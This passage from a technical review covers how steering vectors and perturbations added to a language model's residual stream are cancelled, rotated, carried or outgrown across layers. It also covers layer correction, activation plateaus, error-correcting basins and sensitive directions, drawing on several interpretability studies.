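### Cancelled, rotated, carried or outgrown

Later layers may cancel the vector by writing its opposite. They may also rotate it, so that δ keeps its length but changes direction. This could happen when a layer converts a general instruction, such as "be formal", into preferences for particular words.

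Attention heads can carry the vector's influence to other token positions. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a change to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Altered keys can make later tokens attend more to the changed position, and altered values change what those tokens copy from it. The original δ stays in place because heads copy information without removing it.

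Finally, δ may become a smaller part of the stream even if δ stays the same length, because every layer adds to the stream, which usually gets longer with depth.

The table tracks a vector of length 5 added at right angles to a stream of length 10, assuming that δ stays at right angles to the stream.

| What has happened | Length of δ | Projection of δ on v | Length of clean stream | Cosine between the runs |
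|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just injected | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.894 |
| Four fifths cancelled | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.995 |
| Mostly rotated | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.894 |
| Carried to other positions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.894 |
| Outgrown | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.995 |

The cosine between the runs is the same whether later layers have cancelled most of the added vector or left it unchanged. The projection differs between those two cases, but it falls as much under rotation as under cancellation, so one also needs the length of δ to tell them apart. Carrying is visible only at other positions, where δ starts at zero and then grows.

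An added vector loses influence when the residual stream outgrows it. Each layer normalizes the stream before using it, so in the last row the vector has a fifth of its original strength. This is not compensation, because no component has responded to the intervention and the model's own early contributions fade in the same proportion.

### Apparent recovery in Llama 3.1 8B

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can detect changes to their own activations, gives the most direct report of a fading vector. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "origami" or "betrayal", to the tokens of one sentence out of ten, then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which sentence had received it. The model was right up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but did no better than chance (10%) when they added it at layers 11 to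 20.

Hahami and colleagues compared the residual streams with and without an injected vector. Over the layers after the injection, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively dampens perturbations.

The cosine is weak evidence for this, because growth of the stream would produce the same result. The projection is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the length of the stream, and would have stayed level if the stream had merely grown. Later layers must therefore have responded to the vector, but they could have rotated it instead of cancelling it. Hahami and colleagues also define a third measure, the ratio of the two streams' lengths. This ratio wouldn't show whether the vector was cancelled either, because in the table's example it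 falls from 1.118 to 1.005 both when the vector is mostly cancelled and when the stream outgrows it. The length of δ would be more informative.

Their other measurements suggest that much of the information had moved. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and recorded how each head's attention from the final token changed. In every trial, attention increased most towards the injected sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3. The same was true 67 to 97% of the time for heads in layers 4 to 8, and 37% of the time for heads in the last twelve layers, compared with 20% expected by chance.

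At the final token, the logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The model was turning the injection into an answer over many of the same layers in which the projection decayed, so a falling projection on the original vector doesn't mean that the vector has stopped influencing the model.

### Why late injections fail

Hahami and colleagues say late injections go undetected because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because the network weakens the signal before it can affect the output.

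Attenuation is a poor explanation, because a late injection passes through fewer layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so 29 layers follow an injection at layer 2 and 11 follow one at layer 20. If every layer preserved 90% of the vector, about 5% of the early injection would reach the end, compared with 31% of the late one. Attenuation alone would make late injections easier to detect, unless late layers weakened the vector far more than early ones.

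The shortage of remaining layers is a better explanation. A vector added to an earlier sentence after the last layer wouldn't be attenuated, but it couldn't change the answer because no attention head would be left to carry it to the final token.

The injections may also have been weaker relative to the stream. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and used the same range of strengths at early and late layers, but the same strength is a proportionally smaller change to a longer stream. Setting the strength to a fixed fraction of the stream's length at each layer would show how much of the failure this explains.

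### Vectors that rotate or grow

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tracked vectors that clearly affected the model's output. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve performance on mathematics problems, one vector at a time, each for a single layer. Most of these vectors raised accuracy in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

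Every token receives the same vector, so δ is at first identical for all tokens. In the Qwen model, the cosine between one token's δ and the average δ was still at least 0.8 one layer later. It then declined gradually, though never below 0.3, and rose again in late layers. The decline shows that later layers added parts to δ that varied with the token. δ also quickly became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers, so an early vector doesn't work by turning into the best vector for a later layer.

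By the final layer, however, the average δ was similar for every injection layer except the last, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. A vector added at an early layer can therefore change direction a good deal and still have a consistent effect on the output.

Sinii and colleagues also tested how the last block of the Qwen model processes a vector injected just before it. When the vector skipped the block, accuracy fell to about what a vector trained for the last layer achieves. When it skipped only the attention heads, more than half of the gain remained. Most of the gain therefore came through the MLP and the direct path to the output, and the block's response made the vector more effective.

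Training may explain why these vectors did so well. Reinforcement learning selects vectors by their effect after all the later layers have processed them, so it favours directions that those layers preserve or amplify. Vectors computed from differences between activations, like those of Hahami and colleagues, are not selected this way.

*One Model, Many Minds* (2026), which also used learned vectors, reports that δ grew. The angle between the steered and unsteered streams at the last token increased from about 12° at the steering layer to over 40° at the final layer. Growth of the stream would have reduced this angle, so δ must have grown faster than the stream. If δ was at right angles to the stream, its length rose from about 21% of the stream's to 84%.

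Untrained perturbations can also grow from layer to layer. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared two kinds of perturbation, both of length 5. One changed the stream's direction, and by the final layer the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs had reached a length of 123.8. The other changed only the stream's length, and the difference reached 38.9. According to the paper, normalization absorbs part of a change in length, whereas a change in direction alters attention and spreads from there. Later layers can therefore enlarge a perturbation many times over, although these absolute lengths don't show whether it grew faster than the stream.

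### Neighbouring layers oppose each other

Later layers may treat the model's own additions the same way they treat an injected vector. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream without any intervention. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between the additions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, whereas it should be zero or positive if each layer built on the previous one. If two additions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

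Patrawala and colleagues found this layer correction in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it, possibly because their designs include dropout. Self-repair can evidently occur without layer correction, since the best-documented backup and copy-suppression heads are in GPT-2 Small.

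Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly orthogonal, so a cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Patrawala and colleagues used two null models to judge how surprising the result was. In the first, both additions are random vectors, and their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The threshold they chose for counting a correction, a cosine of −0.1, is more than six standard deviations below zero under this model.

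This null model underestimates how much cosines vary by chance, because real layers write mostly into a limited set of directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 500 to 800 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in a layer's additions. The researchers therefore built a second null model by pairing one layer's addition on one token with the next layer's addition on a different token. The average cosine was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, which puts the threshold about three standard deviations below the average.

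Neighbouring layers read nearly the same stream, so something in it could make them write opposing vectors without one responding to the other. Neither null model rules this out. To test for a response, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's addition by factors from 0 to 2 and observed the next layer. The cosine became more negative, almost linearly, as the addition grew. When they removed the addition entirely, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers, so the next layer wrote some of what was missing.

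This resembles the linear relationship that Ahmad and colleagues found for single neurons and heads, but here the opposition kept increasing up to twice the signal's normal strength. Stronger amplification had less effect, and the next layer's correction began to weaken once the addition exceeded two or three times its normal size.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for steering. It amplified a vector that the model had just produced, rather than an arbitrary one. It also measured cosines, which depend partly on how much the next layer writes in unrelated directions, so a linear trend in cosine does not necessarily mean that the amount cancelled is linear too.

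Training produces layer correction. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, began to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. The pattern also persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalization steps differently. This is evidence against an explanation Patrawala and colleagues considered, in which normalization causes the correction. Because normalization removes information about the stream's length, a layer might add too much to the stream, and the next layer would then correct the excess.

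### Which parts does the next layer remove?

Patrawala and colleagues used a layer's Jacobian to test whether the layer scales down everything the previous layer wrote or removes some parts and keeps others. The Jacobian J is the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If the input changes by a small Δ, the output changes by about JΔ, and the residual stream carries about Δ + JΔ onward.

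They split the symmetric part of the matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, into orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. When a change lies along one of these directions, the layer multiplies its projection onto that direction by 1 + λ. The projection falls to zero when λ = −1, stays the same when λ = 0, and grows by half when λ = 0.5.

The researchers examined 50 cases with layer correction, and in each took the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's addition. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near +0.5, so the next layer removes some parts of the addition and reinforces others. In 50 cases without layer correction, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the addition's variance.

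An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't show whether a layer cancels a vector or rotates it. If a layer turned every vector in some plane by 90 degrees, they would keep their full length, but their projections on their old directions would be zero, and both eigenvalues would be −1. What Patrawala and colleagues call full reversal may therefore be partly rotation. Comparing the length of Δ + JΔ with that of Δ would show how much.

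They suggest that layers "propose and reject", meaning that one layer writes several candidate features and the next gathers more context and removes those that don't fit. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would keep only "million".

The pattern across tokens fits this idea. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline, whose role depends on its surroundings, averaged 12.4 corrections across the network's layers, while "sustainability" averaged 7.6. The number of corrections also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. But the researchers say they did not test the hypothesis. A simpler possible explanation is that the fixed linear function Oskin found to account for most of a layer's output reverses the same directions in every context, without evaluating any candidate.

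The two explanations lead to different predictions about steering. If layers oppose what doesn't fit the text, a vector should persist better in a text that suits its concept than in an unrelated one. A fixed function would oppose the vector about equally in both texts.

Layer correction doesn't fully account for the decay that Hahami and colleagues saw, although both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B. If only the next layer opposed an added vector, the vector's projection would drop once and then level off, but exponential decay requires a similar proportional loss at each layer. The results could still be compatible, because a layer reads only the sum of everything written before it. It may therefore oppose certain directions whichever layer they came from, and an injected vector may lie largely in directions that many layers oppose.

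### A signal the model can compute again

In diffusion language models, later layers correct the representation of one specific quantity, the proportion of tokens already filled in. These models start from a response made up entirely of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. They receive no direct signal of their progress, but *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, represent this proportion. The researchers trained probes, small networks that estimate the proportion from the activations at a given layer.

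They then steered the signal by subtracting the average activation for the current stage and adding the average for another. In a late layer of LLaDA, steering towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, as it would be if more of the response were complete. In early layers, steering had little more effect than adding a random vector of the same length.

Rulli and colleagues injected a steering signal at layer 6 and read the probes at every later layer. By the final blocks, the readings were almost the same as without the injection. Only steering towards stage 100, the end of the process, left a lasting difference. The model also corrected injections less well early in the process, when most tokens were still masked.

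The probes don't measure the injected vector's length, so the vector could have survived in a form they don't detect. They also become less accurate in the last layers, and a probe that defaulted to an average estimate would give the same reading for both runs. These limitations probably aren't the whole explanation, because the probes still detected the difference for stage 100, and the weak effect of shallow steering on the output doesn't depend on probes.

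Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the signal several times. The models can do this because the masked tokens can still be counted in the input. A later layer can therefore restore the right value without detecting the interference. Later layers may not be able to correct a vector for a tone or an opinion in this way, because the text doesn't determine those as precisely.

### Regrowth without return

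A quantity can also return to its old value while the residual stream does not. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studied merged models, made by fine-tuning copies of a model on separate tasks and adding the resulting weight changes to the original. Zhu ran each prompt through four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B: the original, one with only change A, one with only change B, and one with both. At each layer, the cross-term is

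I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(original)

It is zero if the effects of the two changes simply add up. Zhu subtracted it from the merged model's stream at one depth and let the run continue. By the end it had regrown to the following proportion of its usual length:

| Depth of erasure | Cross-term at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

After an erasure at depth 8, the cross-term also regrew in almost its original direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The merged model's stream never returned to its old path, even though this regrowth resembles a network repairing damage. Zhu displaced the stream by the same distance in several directions, including the one that erases the cross-term. At the output, the stream was 1.1 to 3.1 times as far from its old path as when it was first displaced.

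Both results can be true because of how the cross-term is defined. The intervention changes only the merged model's run and leaves the other three alone, so the change in the cross-term equals the change in the merged model's stream. In Zhu's figures, for an erasure at depth 8, this change is about a sixth of the final cross-term. The merged model still contains both weight changes, and its later layers keep producing the cross-term from them. The cross-term grows so much over those layers that the erased part matters little by the end.

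Zhu's measurements also provide a real example of a stream outgrowing a perturbation. The displacements grew, but the stream became 2.5 to 4.7 times as long. As a fraction of the stream's length, a random displacement at depth 8 fell to 26% of its initial value. If a perturbation half as long as the stream behaved the same way and stayed at right angles to it, the cosine between the runs would rise from 0.894 to 0.992, even though the perturbation had grown.

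Displacements in structured directions (those built from the merged models' own activations) kept about twice as much of their relative size as those in random directions. Zhu had predicted that the network would correct the cross-term direction more strongly than the others, but it did not. Zhu therefore describes the cross-term as regenerated and does not claim that the old state lies in a basin that attracts nearby states.

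## Activation plateaus and attracting basins

A fairly large displacement of the residual stream can leave a model's predictions almost unchanged, though Zhu did not find that later layers return the stream to its old path. Researchers call the region around a real activation where predictions barely change an activation plateau. One theory is that plateaus come from the way models suppress noise they create themselves.

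### Noise from superposition

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features, or concepts, than they have dimensions. This works as long as few features are active at once, but the features interfere with one another. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a model that represents the first at strength 1 will also seem to represent the second at strength 0.1.

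Such errors matter little if the model only stores features. When it computes with them, each layer takes in the previous layer's errors and adds its own. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that evaluate logical circuits over many layers, using features that are either off (0) or on (1). In the simplest design, the error could grow exponentially with depth. They therefore placed an error-correction layer after each computing layer, built around the function

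round(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

where ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Readings below 1/3 become 0, readings above 2/3 become 1, and readings in between rise in a straight line. Suppose an absent feature reads 0.1 because of interference, and each layer doubles the error. After three layers it reads 0.8 and looks present. If the network rounds the reading when it is still 0.2, it goes back to 0.

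In the full design, each feature feeds a random set of neurons, with random signs, and the neurons do the rounding. Few features are active at once, so active features rarely share a neuron. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with d neurons per layer can then emulate circuits about d^1.5 wide, so 1,000 neurons per layer can emulate a circuit about 32,000 wide.

Rounding also produces plateaus. The table shows what happens to a reading between 0 and 1 when one, two or three layers round it in turn.

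| Reading | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and each extra layer narrows the steep part to a third of its width. If language models do something similar, small perturbations should have almost no effect until they push some feature past its threshold.

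Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. They also assume that features are binary and sparse, which may not be true of features in real models. Researchers disagree about what happens even in small trained networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute over a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 features. One group argued that the usual version mostly exploits a term that mixes the features together, rather than computing in superposition. Another group got a network to compute in superposition by changing the training loss. Interference also isn't always noise, because a model can arrange features that often occur together so that their overlap helps.

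### An explanation without superposition

A model that behaves correctly should have plateaus whether or not it uses superposition. Many texts differ in ways that don't matter for the next token. For example, putting different worked examples before the same exam question changes the activations slightly but not the right answer. A model that answers correctly each time must give nearly the same output across this cluster of activations. Training doesn't require the same stability around vectors that no text produces. Random perturbations should do little harm in any case, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model reads.

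This argument explains why training would favour plateaus, but not how the layers produce them. In a linear network, moving a tenth of the way from one activation to another would change the output by a tenth of the total difference. With a plateau, the output changes less than that at first and more later. This requires a nonlinear response, so both explanations need something like a threshold. They differ on whether each feature has its own threshold or the model is stable only around the combinations of features that texts produce.

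Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) mention another possibility in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Real activations may lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back onto it. This would correct errors without treating individual features specially. Hänni and colleagues themselves call plateaus only "weak evidence" of an error-correcting mechanism.

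### From one activation to another

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested the noise-suppression theory on GPT-2 Small. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

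The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, at which point the vector differed from the original by 68% of its length. When Heimersheim and Mendel started instead from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

The curve starts flat partly because of how KL divergence is defined. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows roughly with the square of a small change, so even a model with no plateaus would give a curve that starts flat. The comparison with artificial vectors is therefore better evidence of plateaus than the shape of one curve. Heimersheim and Mendel also found the difference when they measured distances between late-layer activations, which don't have this built-in flatness. The difference disappears when the perturbation is made at the last layer, so the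 final conversion into probabilities is unlikely to be the cause. But they concede that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If A and B are the activations of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, the procedure is:

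1. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace A with A + α(B − A).
2. Record the last layer's output, and measure its distance from the output of the normal run.
3. Repeat for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and divide every distance by the one at α = 1.

For pairs of prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and went flat again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, and that similar prompts share one. A straight line can fit this conclusion even though it has no plateau, because dividing by the final distance stretches even a very small total change in the output over the whole scale.

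In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. But both explanations predict this, because training could teach a model either to suppress interference or simply to treat similar texts alike.

Stable regions also seem to be much larger than the regions in which every neuron stays on the same side of its threshold. A path between two unrelated activations appears to cross only one boundary between stable regions, while many neurons presumably switch on or off along it, though Janiak and colleagues did not count the switches.

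They had seen similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. So the Gemma family as a whole is not an exception, whatever caused the earlier result.

### The role of the MLPs

Plateaus build up over many layers. In GPT-2 Large, each layer makes the curve between two activations a little flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle. Early layers contribute somewhat more than late ones, but the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement matters most.

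To find out which part of a layer causes the plateaus, one can fix either its attention output or its MLP output at the average over the path from A to B. In GPT-2 Large, fixing the MLP outputs removes the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs hardly affects the curves. Attention could in principle have produced plateaus too, because softmax flattens out when one position scores far above or below the rest. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, partly from their own observations.

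Plateaus don't require normalization either. They are almost unchanged in the version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. This distinguishes plateaus from the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to rescaling. The MLPs' responses do match the curves. Inside a plateau, a small change in an MLP's input has little effect on its output. At the boundary, the effect rises sharply, and more neurons switch on or off over the same distance.

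The MLPs can produce this pattern without removing a perturbation. In Hänni and colleagues' networks, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so noise that a layer does not respond to goes no further. In a transformer, that noise stays in the residual stream, but the rest of the stream can grow until the noise is small by comparison.

Suppose A and B are 10 apart, and a perturbation moves A by 1 towards B, which is 10% of the way. The perturbation doesn't change the later MLPs' outputs, but their outputs for A and B differ by 90, in the same direction as the original difference. The two end states are 100 apart and the perturbation still has length 1, so the perturbed run ends only 1% of the way from A to B. The curve looks flat although no layer has cancelled anything, so a relative distance can't distinguish this case from real cancellation.

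A threshold also differs from the proportional counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe, because it blocks nearly all of a weak perturbation but lets a strong one through. If thresholds cause plateaus, then plateaus are a separate form of compensation, although both forms can occur in the same model.

### Activations built from autoencoder latents

If plateaus depended only on each feature having its own threshold, any sparse combination of features should sit on one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this in GPT-2 Small by treating the latents of a sparse autoencoder as the model's features. They made two kinds of synthetic activation. For the simpler kind, they replaced each latent active in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, and gave it the original latent's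 strength. For the second kind, they also chose the replacements so that the other latents aligned with the strongest one about as closely as in the real activation.

They then moved each activation towards a random vector in small steps, and counted the steps until the last layer's output had shifted by a fixed distance. Real activations took the most steps, and the simpler synthetic ones took the fewest. The second kind of synthetic activation took about as many steps as random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained very little of the gap.

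Matching the latents' geometry worked much better in another test, in which Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations towards different targets. The output changed fastest after an average of 41 steps for real targets, 43 for the second kind of synthetic target and 52 for random targets. The second kind of synthetic activation therefore behaved much like a real one when used as a target, although it had not when used as a starting point.

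One possible reason is that the latents are not the features the model uses. Another is that stability depends on which features occur together, as the explanation without superposition implies, and the synthetic combinations may be ones that no text produces. The result counts against a simple version of the noise-suppression theory, but it comes from one layer of a small model.

### Circles through an activation

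Finlayson and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, mapped the space around activations in more detail. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They draw a circle around the origin that passes through an activation x:

γ(θ) = |x| × (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one, and u is a direction at right angles to it, also of length one. At θ = 0 the circle is at the activation, and at 180° it is at its opposite. Every point has the same length, so only the direction varies. They pass the points through one or more layers, f, and obtain a distorted loop, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They then measure two things at each angle:

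- Norm growth, |η(θ)| / |γ(θ)|, is how much longer the vector has become.
- Expansion speed, |dη/dθ|, is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Where it is low, neighbouring points end up close together compared with points elsewhere on the circle.

In most layers, real activations lie in a region of modest norm growth, with much higher growth on either side. They often sit on a small peak within that region. Finlayson and colleagues compared them with three kinds of synthetic activation. Random directions of matching length usually fall outside the low-growth region. The other two kinds fall inside it but mostly miss the small peak: "shuffled" activations, which take each coordinate from a different real activation, and "Gaussian" activations, which are drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real activations.

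Norm growth alone can often distinguish real activations from Gaussian ones. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real activation grows more than a randomly chosen synthetic one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Lowest layer tested | Median layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.928 | 0.997 |
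| Qwen 3 8B | 0.478 | 0.830 | 0.965 |

The best layers separate the two kinds almost perfectly, but the first and last layers barely do. Layers therefore respond to some property of real activations that their mean and covariance don't capture. This difference alone doesn't show that the layers correct anything.

Synthetic activations shrank in norm at many layers, while real ones generally grew. Those layers must therefore have added vectors pointing partly opposite to the synthetic activations, which Finlayson and colleagues note is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions.

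Finlayson and colleagues injected 128 synthetic activations at various layers and found that the average norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of real ones through later layers. New circles drawn at each later layer showed the same trend. In Llama, a random direction moved into the low-growth region almost immediately, and a shuffled activation eventually reached a small peak like those of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

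Dilution could explain part of this drift. Each layer adds its own output, so the model's outputs make up a growing share of the stream, which may be why it comes to resemble a real activation. The shrinkage shows that some layers also oppose the injected vector, but we can't tell from norm growth how much each process contributes. A synthetic activation also has no original state to return to, so it can become more like real activations in general without any layer having recovered a particular one.

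### Barriers between real activations

Expansion speed is low around real activations and peaks about 90° away on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call such a low-speed region a basin, and a peak in speed between two activations a barrier. After a single layer, synthetic activations have much the same speed profile as real ones. A difference appears when a circle through two activations passes through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Two real activations usually have a barrier between them, while two synthetic activations usually share one basin. Barrier height separated real pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.963 in Llama, 0.984 in OLMo and 0.938 in Qwen.

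These barriers resemble the jumps between stable regions in the earlier experiments, since a circle through two activations is another path from one to the other. However, random vectors with realistic statistics had no clear plateau in GPT-2 Small, whereas Finlayson and colleagues found similar vectors inside a basin. The older experiments measured the effect after nearly the whole network and the newer ones after a few layers, which may account for the difference. The two sets of experiments also used different models.

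### What "attracting" means

Finlayson and colleagues found evidence that nearby points in a basin end up closer together than points in the surrounding regions do. They call these basins "attracting", but in everyday language and in dynamical systems theory, that word suggests that a displaced state moves back towards where it was, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

For example, two pairs of points might each start 1 apart, one pair inside a basin and the other at a barrier. After several layers, the first pair is 1.5 apart and the second is 4 apart. The basin counts as compressed because 1.5 is less than 4, even though a perturbation inside it has grown by half. Zhu's displacements similarly grew in length while shrinking relative to the stream. Showing a return would require finding that the distance fell below 1 and kept falling.

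A strict attractor would also need the same rule to act on the state repeatedly, so that nearby states converge in the long run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each applies a different function. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) makes this point about its own use of "basin", by which it means a set of states that lead to the same output. This is another definition, because states can produce the same output without moving closer together.

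Relative compression can still protect a prediction, because a perturbation loses influence as the residual stream outgrows it. But any component that reads the perturbation's direction can still detect it. A perturbation large enough to cross a barrier moves the stream into a neighbouring basin, where the same compression keeps it close to the wrong activations. Finlayson and colleagues also found separate basins along directions that steer refusal and the language of the answer.

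Many of the probes removed the context, leaving only the token being probed and a marker for the beginning of the text. This isolates the MLPs but prevents attention from bringing in information from earlier words. In normal use, attention could restore what a perturbation has overwritten, or carry the perturbation to other positions. The norm-growth profiles looked similar with the full context. The basins found in speed measurements without context describe how the layers transform a nearly isolated token, and their boundaries may lie elsewhere when the model reads a whole text.

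## Why some directions escape compensation

The effect of adding a vector to a model's activations depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. In some directions, a short vector is enough to change the output, while in most others a vector of the same length does very little. The effect may be weak because later layers cancel the added vector, which is compensation, or because the vector stays in the residual stream without any later component reading it.

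### Pushes towards other activations

Heimersheim and Mendel moved activations in GPT-2 Small either towards the activation of another text or towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The predictions changed after a shorter move when the target was a real activation. The proposed explanation was that two real activations differ in only a couple of hundred features, so each feature changes a lot and soon passes its error-correction threshold. A move of the same length towards a random vector would change many more features, each by less.

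Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Pushing an activation x towards y means adding a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x while adding part of y. If x and y are equally long and at right angles, half of the push's squared length comes from removing x. Adding a single feature direction doesn't involve subtracting x, so the two kinds of push can't be compared fairly.

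Lee and Heimersheim therefore used y − z, where y and z both come from other texts. They tested these "mixture" directions on about 2 million tokens at layer 6. Pushes that removed part of x had more effect than mixtures of the same length. Mixtures of real activations had about the same effect as mixtures of random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Both had more effect than isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that models are more sensitive along directions in which their activations usually vary. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was now less confident in its result.

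Removing part of x doesn't by itself explain the original difference, because a push towards a random vector does that too. The destination may also matter. A push towards y ends at an activation that the model would produce for another text, so it has to leave the stable region around x, whereas a push along y − z has no such destination. The original result may therefore have come from crossing a boundary and not from feature directions. Giglemiani and colleagues also pushed activations towards targets, so their comparison of real and synthetic targets has the same ambiguity.

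### Reconstruction errors

Earlier in 2024, researchers had found a related puzzle in sparse autoencoders. Replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing each activation with a random point equally far from the original. The autoencoders' errors seemed to lie in exactly the directions to which the model was most sensitive, and researchers called these errors pathological.

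Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with mixture directions as the baseline. At layer 6, errors and mixtures of equal length had nearly the same effect. The gap also narrowed at most other layers, but by varying amounts. Much of the puzzle therefore came from the isotropic baseline, most of whose length lies in directions that have little effect.

The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Features that Make a Difference*, point out that standard training uses only the activations, so it tends to miss features that are small but strongly affect the output. Leaving out such a feature would produce a small error vector with a large effect on the output.

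Results for the latents' own directions were also mixed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported preliminary evidence that these directions influence a four-layer model more than expected by chance, but warned that isotropic noise is a weak baseline. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, latent directions always had more effect than isotropic ones, but they had more effect than mixtures only for some autoencoders. Latent directions had more effect when they came from autoencoders that use fewer latents per token. Surprisingly, training autoencoders to preserve the model's output did not produce more influential directions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the resulting directions were closer to isotropic.

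### Pure directions and mixtures

The choice of baseline matters less if candidate features are compared with mixtures of themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this in June 2026. They built "pure" directions from matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between their activations. There were 33 such directions: 14 for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B:

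1. Take the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token text.
2. Rotate it towards a pure direction without changing its length, and measure how far the stream moves at the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the angle at which the median movement over 30 texts passes a threshold. The threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive direction of the pair can produce.
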